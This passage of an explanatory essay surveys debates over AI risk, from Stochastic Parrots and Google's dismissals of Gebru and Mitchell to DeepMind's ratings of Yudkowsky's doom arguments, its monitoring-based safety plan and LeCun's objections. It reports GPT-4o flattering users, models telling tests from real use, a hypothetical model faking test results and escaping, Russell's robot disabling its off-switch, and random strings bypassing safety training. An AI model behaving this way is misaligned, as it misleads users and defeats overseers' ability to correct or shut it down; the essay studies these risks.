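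Experiments mostly support the second objection, at least over short periods. In the mood study Chollet had in mind (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), Facebook altered the emotional tone of 689,003 users' feeds for a week. When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about a tenth of a percentage point. Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did find an effect on X. After users saw more or fewer posts hostile to the other party for ten days, their feelings towards that party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

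Two points in ten days is far from the hijacking of beliefs that Chollet feared. But he was writing about years of exposure to a system that is trying to change opinions, and no outside researcher has tested that. The loop has since spread to chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed. The company had not intended the flattery, but the model had learned what pleased people, much as Chollet's argument would predict.

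### What *Stochastic Parrots* argued

Chollet criticised how companies used AI. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) also asked whether they should be building such large systems at all. Gebru and Mitchell wrote it with two linguists at the University of Washington, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. Language models had grown from 340 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, in Google's BERT to about 1.6 trillion in another Google model barely two years later, and the four wanted to know the downsides of this race for size.

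"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the energy and money that large language models require. It cited an estimate that one elaborate search for a better model design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than fifty times what an average person causes in a year. It argued that the benefits went mainly to speakers of English and a few other languages, while the people most exposed to climate change, such as those in the Maldives, gained little.

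Bender and colleagues turned next to the training data. A huge collection of text from the internet doesn't represent everybody, because some people write far more of the internet than others. OpenAI had gathered the text for GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Crude filtering can make this worse. Developers who throw out every page containing a word from a list of obscenities also throw out pages where gay and transgender people discuss their own lives. A model trained on the remaining text picks up the prejudices in that text, and because the text is fixed at one moment, the model can preserve attitudes that society is abandoning. Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation debt" for collections too big for anyone to describe properly.

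The title comes from their argument about meaning. A language model learns which words tend to follow which. On their account it works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, without reference to what the words mean, like a parrot with a random element ("stochastic" means governed by chance). People still find meaning in fluent text because they are used to text from other humans, who mean something by it, so they trust the output more than they should. In an early case, in 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The translation read smoothly, so the officers saw no sign in it that it might be wrong.

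They recommended that developers weigh the environmental damage and the financial cost before starting. Developers should collect no more data than they can document, and record where it came from and whom it represents. They should also ask the people a system may affect what they need from it, and hold a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out the likely causes. Companies had already shown that they would accept some of this. Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues had proposed *model cards*, short documents stating what a model is for, how well it works for different groups and where it fails. Google began publishing them in 2019, and other developers later adopted them.

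### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

In November 2020, after Google's internal reviewers had approved the paper for conference submission, managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove all Google employees' names. She asked who had made this decision and why, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. She also emailed an internal group of women and their allies, telling them to stop working on diversity documents because the company did not act on them. On 2 December Google told her that it was accepting her resignation immediately, and that her email to the group was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

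Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had submitted the paper a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues disputed Dean's account of the review procedure. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

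Dean had a point about efficiency. In 2021 he and several colleagues calculated that the 284-tonne figure, which came from earlier research, was 88 times too high for that search. But an inflated number is a reason to correct a paper, and the conference's reviewers were there to ask for corrections. Removing names would have left every alleged error in print, so that demand is harder to explain as quality control.

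Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outsiders signed a protest letter. Mitchell searched her work email with an automated script for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her the next month, saying that she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. The conference published the paper that March, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to its acknowledgements, an employer had required other authors to remove their names.

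Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised that Gebru's departure had led some staff to doubt their place at the company, and promised a review. Google did not publish the review's findings. It put Marian Croak in charge of its responsible-AI teams, changed how it handled sensitive departures and tied senior executives' performance reviews partly to diversity goals. It also promised clearer rules for approving research. Reuters had reported in December 2020 that Google was giving papers on "sensitive topics" an extra review and had asked some authors to avoid portraying its technology negatively. Most of Google's changes concerned personnel. None committed the company to the limits on data and scale that the paper had recommended, and it went on building larger models.

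### Why "AI ethics" and "AI safety" parted company

The dismissals made Gebru and Mitchell the best-known figures in a field usually called AI ethics, which studies bias, surveillance, labour conditions and the power of technology companies. "AI safety" had by then become associated with alignment and existential risk, and many in AI ethics refuse that label, although the two fields share many complaints. Both object to releasing systems that nobody has tested properly. The office robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the language models that Bender and colleagues describe both fail partly because they learned from the wrong data.

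One reason is that talk of an AI system "going rogue" shifts blame to the system and away from the company that chose to build and sell it. Another is that warnings about language models taking over the world add to the hype, because they assume the models are, or soon will be, immensely capable, which is also what their makers tell investors. A third is an objection to the movement's ideas and funding. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) grew out of a group of philosophies with roots in eugenics, and that rich believers in those philosophies paid for much of the work on both building AGI and making it safe.

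The quarrel became public in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its first footnote cited *Stochastic Parrots*. Gebru and her co-authors responded that the letter was spreading fear about imaginary digital minds, while real harm came from companies that exploited workers, took data without permission and concentrated power in a few hands. They asked for rules requiring companies to disclose synthetic media and document their training data. Two months later Hinton left Google and told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not "as existentially serious" as his own. For people who had lost their jobs over those concerns, this confirmed the suspicion that distant dangers would always take priority over the ones they studied.

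Safety researchers can reply that extinction would also kill the people whom AI ethics wants to protect, and that documenting present harms does not rule out future ones. A philosophy's origins also do not show that its predictions are false. The responsibility argument is stronger, but it applies to the language people use. One can believe that a future system might resist its operators and still blame the company that deployed it. Mitchell has since moved somewhat closer to the safety researchers. In 2025 she and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued that developers should not build fully autonomous AI agents, because the risks to people grow as a system gains more control.

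### What later systems did to both arguments

The claims in *Stochastic Parrots* that have held up worst are about what language models can do. Bender and colleagues suggested that the models did well on tests of understanding by exploiting patterns in the wording, and that the field might have been "led down the garden path". In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 open mathematical problems in one test, with proofs that a computer program checked, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The model could not have copied those solutions from the internet. Defenders of the paper can say that developers no longer train models on text alone, since they also reward correct answers and let the models run code. That defense may work for the claim about what text alone can teach, but it does not support the practical suggestion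 that building ever larger language models would lead nowhere.

The predicted harms occurred even as models improved. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Later that year Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of links to billions of pictures that developers had used to train image generators. This is roughly what "documentation debt" means in practice. Much stronger models still make fluent errors. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra's "hallucination rate" on one test of knowledge was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. This means that when Astra failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know.

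Chollet has publicly revised his opinion of AI's abilities. In 2019 he designed a test, now called ARC-AGI, made of visual puzzles that are easy for people and that a system cannot solve by memorising examples. Scores rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%, which Chollet called a "surprising and important step-function increase" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024). He did not attribute the increase to size alone. In a 2025 talk summarised in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path*, he said that simply scaling up models had run its course and that the future lay with systems that adapt to new problems as they arise.

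The third version of Chollet's test, from March 2026, puts a system into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The gap between the two scores partly supports Chollet's view, since the same model did far better with better software around it. But he had expected a leading model to take about a year to master the test, and it took six months. He wrote that the speed of progress "will surprise a lot of people", in a post copied into a Hacker News discussion started by the pseudonymous commenter intenex.

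He has also brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine. In 2017 he wrote that people would develop superhuman AI together "over centuries". He can expect AGI sooner and still reject an intelligence explosion, because his argument about bottlenecks concerns what happens once such systems exist. But any reassurance he can offer now depends much more on that argument than on AI being far away.

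## DeepMind's alignment team marks the arguments for doom, 2022

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had answered Chollet on the intelligence explosion five years earlier, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that AGI would kill everyone. He argued that people would have to get alignment right on the first try that mattered, using immature methods, not that alignment was impossible. He compared this with neural networks, which relied for decades on the sigmoid, a complicated and fragile function, before researchers discovered that the much simpler max(x, 0) worked better. He expected alignment researchers to still be using their equivalent of sigmoids when the first dangerous system arrived.

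That summer, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, recorded how much they agreed with each argument. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist on the team, published the results on 12 August as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The participants stressed that they were not speaking for the company or its safety researchers in general.

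Each row of the published tables covers one argument, with the ratings sorted from agreement to disagreement, so a column does not show one person's answers. This kept the answers anonymous, but the tables don't show whether the rejections came mostly from a few members or were spread across the whole team.

Krakovna also pointed out that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much danger followed from it, and that a single rating could not record both. On eight of the 43 arguments, at least one member mostly agreed but called the statement misleading. For example, one member mostly agreed that human raters make systematic errors, but hoped to build an oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model could not easily exploit those errors.

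### What the team accepted

The nine arguments that drew the most agreement make up much of the case for doom. The team agreed that AI will not stop improving at the human level, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could easily take over. It also agreed that methods that make a system good at the tasks people want will make it good at tasks they don't want, and that training a system on exactly the right objective does not ensure that it will adopt that objective. Another point of agreement was that *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, tends to conflict with planning towards a goal. This argument is close to instrumental convergence, which Joshua Achiam at OpenAI doubts.

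The team took the prospect of highly capable AI seriously. One member strongly agreed that AI would surpass human ability and learn from less evidence than people need, and thought this might be a major source of disagreement with other machine-learning researchers. But members often qualified their agreement. On the claim that a system with "sufficiently high" cognitive powers could take over, one said the words "sufficiently high" were "doing a lot of the work". Another thought that if developers were careless, a system able only to send text could probably take over by advising large numbers of people who deferred to it, but doubted that it would happen in the way Yudkowsky imagined.

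### The steps in dispute

Some members explained their ratings in comments. The table counts those comments for nine of the arguments, so no row adds up to eight.

| Argument | Agree or mostly agree | Unclear | Disagree or mostly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence could easily take over | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment must work on the first critical try | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | 0 | 3 | 1 |
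| Building only weak or narrow systems is not enough | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Someone must carry out a "pivotal act" | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Many problems appear only above some level of intelligence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Abilities will grow fast and break several safeguards at once | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody knows how to give a system particular inner goals, or check for them | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| No output that humans can check is powerful enough to save the world | 0 | 0 | 2 |

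The comments do not always reflect the ratings. Krakovna listed the argument about fast growth among those the team found most controversial, but none of the four people who commented on it disagreed with it.

A *pivotal act* is one large task, done with a powerful AI, that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. A common example is destroying the world's AI chips. The argument that such an act is necessary was among those the team rejected most firmly. Members accepted that the period of acute danger has to end somehow, but thought people could end it at a human pace, through tighter restrictions, better regulation and better alignment methods. One thought Yudkowsky had the politics backwards, because only a tiny group wants to build an extremely ambitious AGI and most of the world would support not building it.

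Much of Yudkowsky's pessimism depends on this step. A system that can disable every rival can also do enormous harm, so a lab that must build one has to solve alignment in its hardest form. If weaker systems are enough, the lab can start with an easier problem, and safety research on those systems is worth doing. A team member told a reader that this meant only that ordinary strategies would reduce the risk more than a pivotal act would, not that the risk could fall to zero.

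Opinions about cooperation were tentative. One member thought a worldwide agreement would be very difficult, but that Western labs could feasibly cooperate and might buy enough time that way. The team concluded that it could help by working on computing power governance, publication norms, and demonstrations of misalignment that would persuade outsiders. One reader cited as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries almost eliminated ozone-depleting chemicals. Another replied that those chemicals had never mattered much to the economy and were easy to replace. Yudkowsky argued that restraint by the leading powers only buys time, because cheaper hardware and better software eventually put AGI within reach of weaker ones.

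The team also asked whether developers will know how capable their models are. Developers who know this can hold a model back until alignment catches up, but that plan fails if abilities arrive suddenly or the model hides them. One member expected researchers to find early demonstrations of the worst problems in weaker systems, while another thought many problems would appear early and many would not. This implied that the team should work on better ways to monitor and control capabilities.

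On corrigibility, members hoped to avoid building systems that optimize only for outcomes. They proposed rewarding a system for how it works instead of what it achieves, limiting its information about its own situation, and confining it to narrow domains. Those who doubted that inner goals would remain uncontrollable placed their hopes on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and the team planned to expand that research. It also planned to test Yudkowsky's warning that training a system to look harmless under inspection may teach it to evade detection. In November Krakovna gathered the exercise and the team's posts on how AI might cause a catastrophe into a series, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*.

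### How the disputed steps have fared

Krakovna reviewed the exercise around the end of 2023. She had not repeated the survey, but she guessed that the spread of opinion on the team "probably still holds" or had shifted somewhat towards disagreement with Yudkowsky. She had become more optimistic about global cooperation, because many more people had acknowledged the risks that year. Researchers had designed concrete tests of dangerous abilities, though she thought it was not yet clear how well they measured what mattered. Models' ability to deceive had so far lagged a bit behind their usefulness for alignment research, and the best models showed surprisingly little of the single-minded pursuit of outcomes that Yudkowsky predicted. Her caution about tests was wise, since some models can now tell an evaluation from real use.

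In April 2026 the pseudonymous writer lc, who is not an alignment researcher, reassessed the list in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. lc still agreed with most of it, but concluded that four years of progress had fit Paul Christiano's views better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano had accepted about half the list in 2022 and disputed most of the rest. He had expected developers to train models on many short tasks, and people working closely with those models to make the first big gains in science and engineering. By lc's account, that is roughly what happened. The sudden leap in capability that Yudkowsky feared had not come, even though companies were already using AI heavily in AI research. METR later estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, which would be an acceleration but not a leap of that kind.

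lc also rejected a claim that the DeepMind team had accepted, that useful abilities bring unwanted ones with them. Companies spend billions of dollars training models in particular skills, and those skills improve much faster than the rest. If that continues, a developer could build a system that is good at checking other systems for misbehaviour but poor at seizing power. Oliver Habryka, who runs the website where the list and both responses appeared, objected in the comments that models trained as software engineers also become better lawyers. He added that software engineering and AI research are among the very skills one would prefer a dangerous system to lack.

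Another commenter pointed out that danger can jump even when capability rises smoothly. Several models in a row may be harmless and pass every test. The next, only slightly better, may be the first that can fake its test results, tamper with the training of its successors and copy itself out of the company. Four years without a leap do little to rule this out, because the years before such a model would look the same.

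### A safety plan that depends on gradual progress

DeepMind's researchers turned some of their 2022 opinions into planning assumptions in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Rohin Shah heads the company's AGI safety and alignment work, and Krakovna was a core contributor. The researchers assume that nothing fundamental limits current methods to human-level ability, that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that AI may speed up its own development. They also assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will not jump while computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, but the plan depends on each step being small enough for developers to test and correct their methods before the next.

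Shah and colleagues divide the risks into four overlapping areas:

- *Misuse.* A user tells the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, for example by helping to attack critical infrastructure.
- *Misalignment.* The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. It might give confident answers that satisfy human checkers although it has the information to know they are wrong.
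- *Mistakes.* The system causes harm without knowing it. An AI running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- *Structural risks.* Harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The plan covers misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, DeepMind tests whether a model has dangerous abilities and, if it does, restricts access, monitors users and guards the model against theft. The plan has two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, using AI to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone. For instance, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. The second is to assume that training has failed and treat the model like an employee who may be untrustworthy, with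 limited access and constant monitoring.

Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and releasing systems in stages, to prevent most severe mistakes. They leave out structural risks because these often require new norms or institutions. They also postpone work on the novel risks of superintelligence, and plan for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their definitions of misuse and misalignment would also exclude a news feed that manipulates its users exactly as its owner wishes, which was Chollet's fear, because both require a user or an AI to act against the developer's intent.

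Announcing the plan on 2 April, Google DeepMind (2025) argued that "even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously and prevented", which does not require a high p(doom). *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (Nolan, 2025) quoted critics from opposite sides. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, called the plan an admirable effort but said "much more is needed", because people are far closer to building such systems than to understanding how to control them. Krakovna, like Aguirre, co-founded the institute, according to the introduction to the interview *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the non-profit AI Now Institute, considered AGI too loosely defined for rigorous scientific evaluation.

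Google replied that its approach could work with more than one definition of AGI. That is a fair answer to Khlaaf, since a company can test whether a model helps hackers without deciding whether it is AGI, but it does not answer Aguirre. Shah and colleagues describe their plan as a research agenda with many open problems, and much of it would fail if the continuity assumption is wrong.

When a reader asked in 2022 whether DeepMind's alignment team could stop a project, Krakovna answered that it could only make recommendations and contribute to decisions. She hoped to influence those decisions by persuading colleagues and building relationships with the people who make them. She thought a binding veto might not achieve much, because the people behind a blocked project could leave and start their own company. In December 2025 Shah told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment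 was plausible but unlikely. He thought getting safety work done within the competing constraints of a leading AI company was harder than working out what safety work to do.

### Alex Turner's "Simple Explanation"

Alex Turner, a research scientist on DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team and one of the plan's core contributors, also thinks the harder problems lie outside computer science. On 2 July 2025 he posted *A Simple Explanation of AGI Risk* under his username, TurnTrout. The post is based on a talk at his old college and gives only his own views.

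Turner's argument that AI could cause extinction rests on instrumental convergence, the familiar idea that a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with ours would have reason to gain influence and stop people from getting in its way. He thinks there is a good chance a superintelligence would try to take power. But he does not think it is hard, "as a question of computer science", to get an AI to prioritise the goals its developers intended. Asked whether we are doomed, he answers "Maybe, but probably not. But maybe."

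His gut feeling is that AGI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and he gives three reasons to keep worrying. Researchers cannot experiment on superintelligence before it exists, so methods that work today may fail when it is too late to correct them. Companies are racing, and safety research can lose out to work that makes AI smarter. Totalitarian governments will also use superintelligence if they can. The first reason concerns whether the technical methods work, but the other two would remain even if every alignment problem had a known solution, because people would still have to choose to use it, and for good ends. Turner wishes the AI boom had never happened.

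Several readers thought Turner had dismissed the technical problem too easily. One was shocked, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, had worked on it for two decades without solving it. Someone replied that the institute had failed because its assumptions were mistaken. A more specific objection was that existing methods have not instilled the intended goals faithfully enough to work once a system can escape human control, and have not worked far outside the conditions of training, such as when AI runs much of the world's research and security. Turner concedes part of this in his first reason for worry. His claim about computer science is well supported only for systems that people can still correct.

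### What eight alignment researchers can tell us

In the exercise, people whose job is to prevent a catastrophe doubted particular steps in the argument that it will happen. The probabilities of the steps multiply, as in the worked example of Persons A and B, so doubting one step can keep someone's estimate of the risk low even if they accept all the others.

The members' own estimates are not known, but Krakovna and Shah have given figures elsewhere that are close to Turner's. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna put the chance that AI causes extinction within 15 years at around 10%. In 2019, before joining DeepMind, Shah gave a very rough 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without further efforts by people focused on the long-term future, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*.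 A 10% risk is moderate compared with Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but it is twice the median in the large survey of AI researchers.

The results also depend on who took part. Krakovna estimated that DeepMind's two alignment teams had the equivalent of about 20 to 25 full-time staff in 2022, so the eight participants were perhaps a third of them. People who think the danger is imaginary are unlikely to join an alignment team, and people who think the problem is hopeless, or that no one should be building AGI, are unlikely to join one at DeepMind. Those who do join will tend to believe that the problem is serious but solvable, whether or not it is. Their salaries may also incline them to believe this, although anonymity reduced the pressure to please their employer.

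This is a reason to give little weight to how many members agreed with each argument and more to their reasons, which anyone can check. A comparison with other laboratories, or with engineers outside the safety teams, would have helped. Krakovna shared a blank copy of the spreadsheet and hoped other groups would repeat the survey, with separate ratings for each argument and for its implications. A few people asked for the template, but by the time of her review she knew of no group that had repeated the survey.

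## Sceptics in charge: Yann LeCun at Meta and the founders of Cohere

Some sceptics have had more power than DeepMind's alignment team, which could only advise its company. Yann LeCun set up the AI research laboratory at Facebook, now Meta, in 2013, and later became the company's chief AI scientist. Aidan Gomez and Nick Frosst co-founded Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, and could therefore write their doubts into its safety policy.

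LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. Other optimists rely on his reputation, a habit that Joshua Achiam at OpenAI has criticised. LeCun thinks today's language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and he doubts that the machines he expects to replace them will bring doom. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with a senior Google executive, he had no doubt that machines would one day match people in every domain, but thought that "we will still be their boss".

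### Why text may not be enough

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. LeCun has several reasons for thinking that this cannot produce human-level intelligence.

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, compared a model's training text with what a small child sees. The text came to about 10 trillion tokens, or 20 trillion bytes, and a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If two million fibres in the optic nerves each carry ten bytes a second, the child has received about 1.1 quadrillion bytes, more than 50 times as much as the text contains. LeCun thinks this is why a teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours and a ten-year-old can learn to clear a table in one go, while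 robots struggle with both.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman objected that language is already compressed, and that a model could work out gravity from all the jokes people make about dropped cups. LeCun replied that people rarely write down what everyone learned as a baby. But his byte count is a crude measure of knowledge. It counts an hour of staring at a blank wall the same as an hour of watching a carpenter, and children born blind learn to reason without any visual data. LeCun could answer that touch carries about as much information as sight.

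LeCun thinks models lack a *world model*, an internal model that predicts how an action will change a situation. He and his colleagues spent about ten years trying to train one by having systems predict the next frames of a video. The systems failed because some details are unpredictable, such as the texture of a carpet that the camera has not reached yet. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract description of the next scene that leaves out such details. He compares this with the gas laws, which predict the pressure in a container without tracking individual molecules.

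His other main complaint is that language models don't plan. They use the same amount of computation for every token, so a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one with an answer of the same length. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning, or to produce many candidate answers and pick the best. LeCun told Manyika that such systems are "no longer pure LLMs" and that their search is still very primitive, because it takes place in words rather than in an abstract representation.

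If that answer is right, his claim about pure language models can still be true, but it matters less because the companies he criticises are selling the hybrids. His 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things language models were not good for. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that AI mostly reproduces what people already know, but he now made an exception for mathematics and software, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a report for the Korean site iNews24. This concession doesn't affect his claims about the physical world, because they don't depend on mathematics.

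### The compounding-error formula

LeCun's best-known argument uses one line of algebra. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never get back. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the chance of getting every token right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 1,000 tokens it is about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance at that length, a model could make only about one error per 1,400 tokens. Better training can reduce *e*, but for any fixed *e* above zero, a long enough answer is almost certain to fail. LeCun concluded on his slide that these models are "doomed" without a major redesign.

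The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, asks whether real systems meet its assumptions, especially when something checks their output. LeCun acknowledged the problem when he told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption". PPC Land quotes slides from a New York University seminar that state this assumption beside the formula, but the Harvard slide omitted it.

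A model that checks its work breaks both assumptions, because what it writes next depends on whether it has noticed a mistake, and a mistake need not be permanent. Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability 1% at each token, as before, but that a model on the wrong track recovers with probability *r* at each token. The chance of being on track then settles at r / (e + r), however long the answer gets. With invented figures:

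| Length in tokens | Chance of being on track, no recovery | Chance of being on track, r = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% |

The last column gives the chance that the final answer is right, even if some tokens along the way were wrong, because only the final answer matters when a model works through a problem before answering.

An outside checker helps even if the model never notices its own errors. Suppose the 1,000-token task is split into ten stages of 100 tokens, each with a 37% chance of success on one attempt. If the model can try each stage up to ten times, until a perfect checker accepts the result, its chance of passing a stage rises to about 99%, and its chance of completing all ten to about 90%. This assumes that repeated attempts don't all fail in the same way. The method suits programs and mathematical proofs because a computer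 can run or check them, as LeCun pointed out to Manyika. These are also the two areas he exempted in Seoul.

The formula is more useful where nobody can check the work or reverse the damage. A model can rewrite a bad paragraph, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted a customer's records may not be able to undo the action. LeCun also argues, without relying on the formula, that models are unreliable because developers can train them on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the rest are too varied to cover. He told Fridman that adding a string of random characters to a prompt could make a model ignore its safety training.

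### The coffee robot

LeCun's case against doom is meant to hold even if AI becomes powerful. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because both helped our primate ancestors reproduce. In their view, AI has no survival instinct unless somebody gives it one, because it did not evolve. Orangutans are clever, but they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun worried more about weapons, lost jobs and inequality.

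This does not answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which does not depend on instinct. In the Facebook discussion that followed, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that disables that person. If the chance of being switched off is 1%, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of success from 99% to 100%. The best plan for fetching coffee therefore includes pressing the button, although the robot feels no hatred and has no wish for power.

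LeCun replied that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. In the example, a small penalty for disabling the person is enough. If the coffee is worth one point, any penalty above 0.01 points makes leaving the button alone the better plan. LeCun added that designers could correct the objective when problems appeared, and that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He also said that a specialised machine built to stop a rogue AI would always beat it if the two had similar computing power.

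The difficulty is knowing what to penalise. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. A penalty for disabling people would not have prevented the force field.

LeCun cited Facebook as evidence that designers fix their mistakes, since the company had stopped maximising clicks and later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his own point, because capable engineers had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. The example supports both of them, since Facebook could change its objective, but did so only after billions of people had used the product, and its feed had no way to prevent the change. When LeCun wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such", Russell offered climate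 change as a counterexample.

Bengio tried to identify the remaining disagreement. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, so the two sides could agree on the probability and still disagree about what to do. Bengio also feared that as systems grew more powerful, they could more easily exploit a faulty objective and people would have less time to react. LeCun proposed using equally powerful AI to set the objectives. Bengio replied that systems trained to evaluate other systems tend to be biased.

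Bengio later became far more alarmed than he was in 2019, though he too hopes for a technical solution. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he still warned about self-preservation and deception in AI, but that research at his non-profit, LawZero, had raised his optimism "by a big margin".

### Safety by design

LeCun calls his own proposal *objective-driven AI*. The system would use a world model to imagine the results of different actions, and then choose the sequence that best meets its objectives. In simplified form, it looks for the actions that minimise

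T(final state) + G(state 1) + G(state 2) + … + G(final state)

where T measures how far the system is from completing its task, and G, the *guardrail*, measures how badly a predicted state breaks a safety rule. LeCun's example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. At the highest level the system reduces its distance from Paris, which gives it the smaller task of reaching the airport, which in turn gives it the task of going down to the street and finding a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level. A plan that got to the airport sooner by driving through a crowd would lose, because the system would predict the injuries and count them before it acted.

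This has an advantage over training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. An unusual prompt may fall outside the examples the chatbot learned from, whereas an objective-driven system would check every plan against the same rules. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes part of the design as "hard-wired and immutable", meaning that learning cannot change it.

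But someone still has to write G, and while a collision with a pedestrian is fairly easy to define, deception and an unfair concentration of power are much harder. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the hard-wired part of the objective leaves researchers with a difficult, unsolved problem. Planning can also make errors in the world model more dangerous. A system that compares thousands of plans will tend to find those whose harm it has failed to predict, because they look better than they are. LeCun's own list of open problems includes planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain.

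LeCun's fixed guardrails are in some tension with his answer to Russell that designers must be able to change objectives quickly. The two are compatible if engineers can edit the guardrails and the system can't. But planning towards a goal tends to conflict with corrigibility, or accepting correction, as DeepMind's team accepted, so from the beginning the guardrails would have to stop the system from resisting edits.

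LeCun expects engineers to deal with AI safety problems gradually. When OpenAI said in 2023 that it aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, he replied that nobody "solves" safety for jet engines, cars or rockets either, and that engineers refine them continuously. He has also compared worrying about superhuman AI today with worrying about jet engine safety in 1920, before anyone had built a jet engine.

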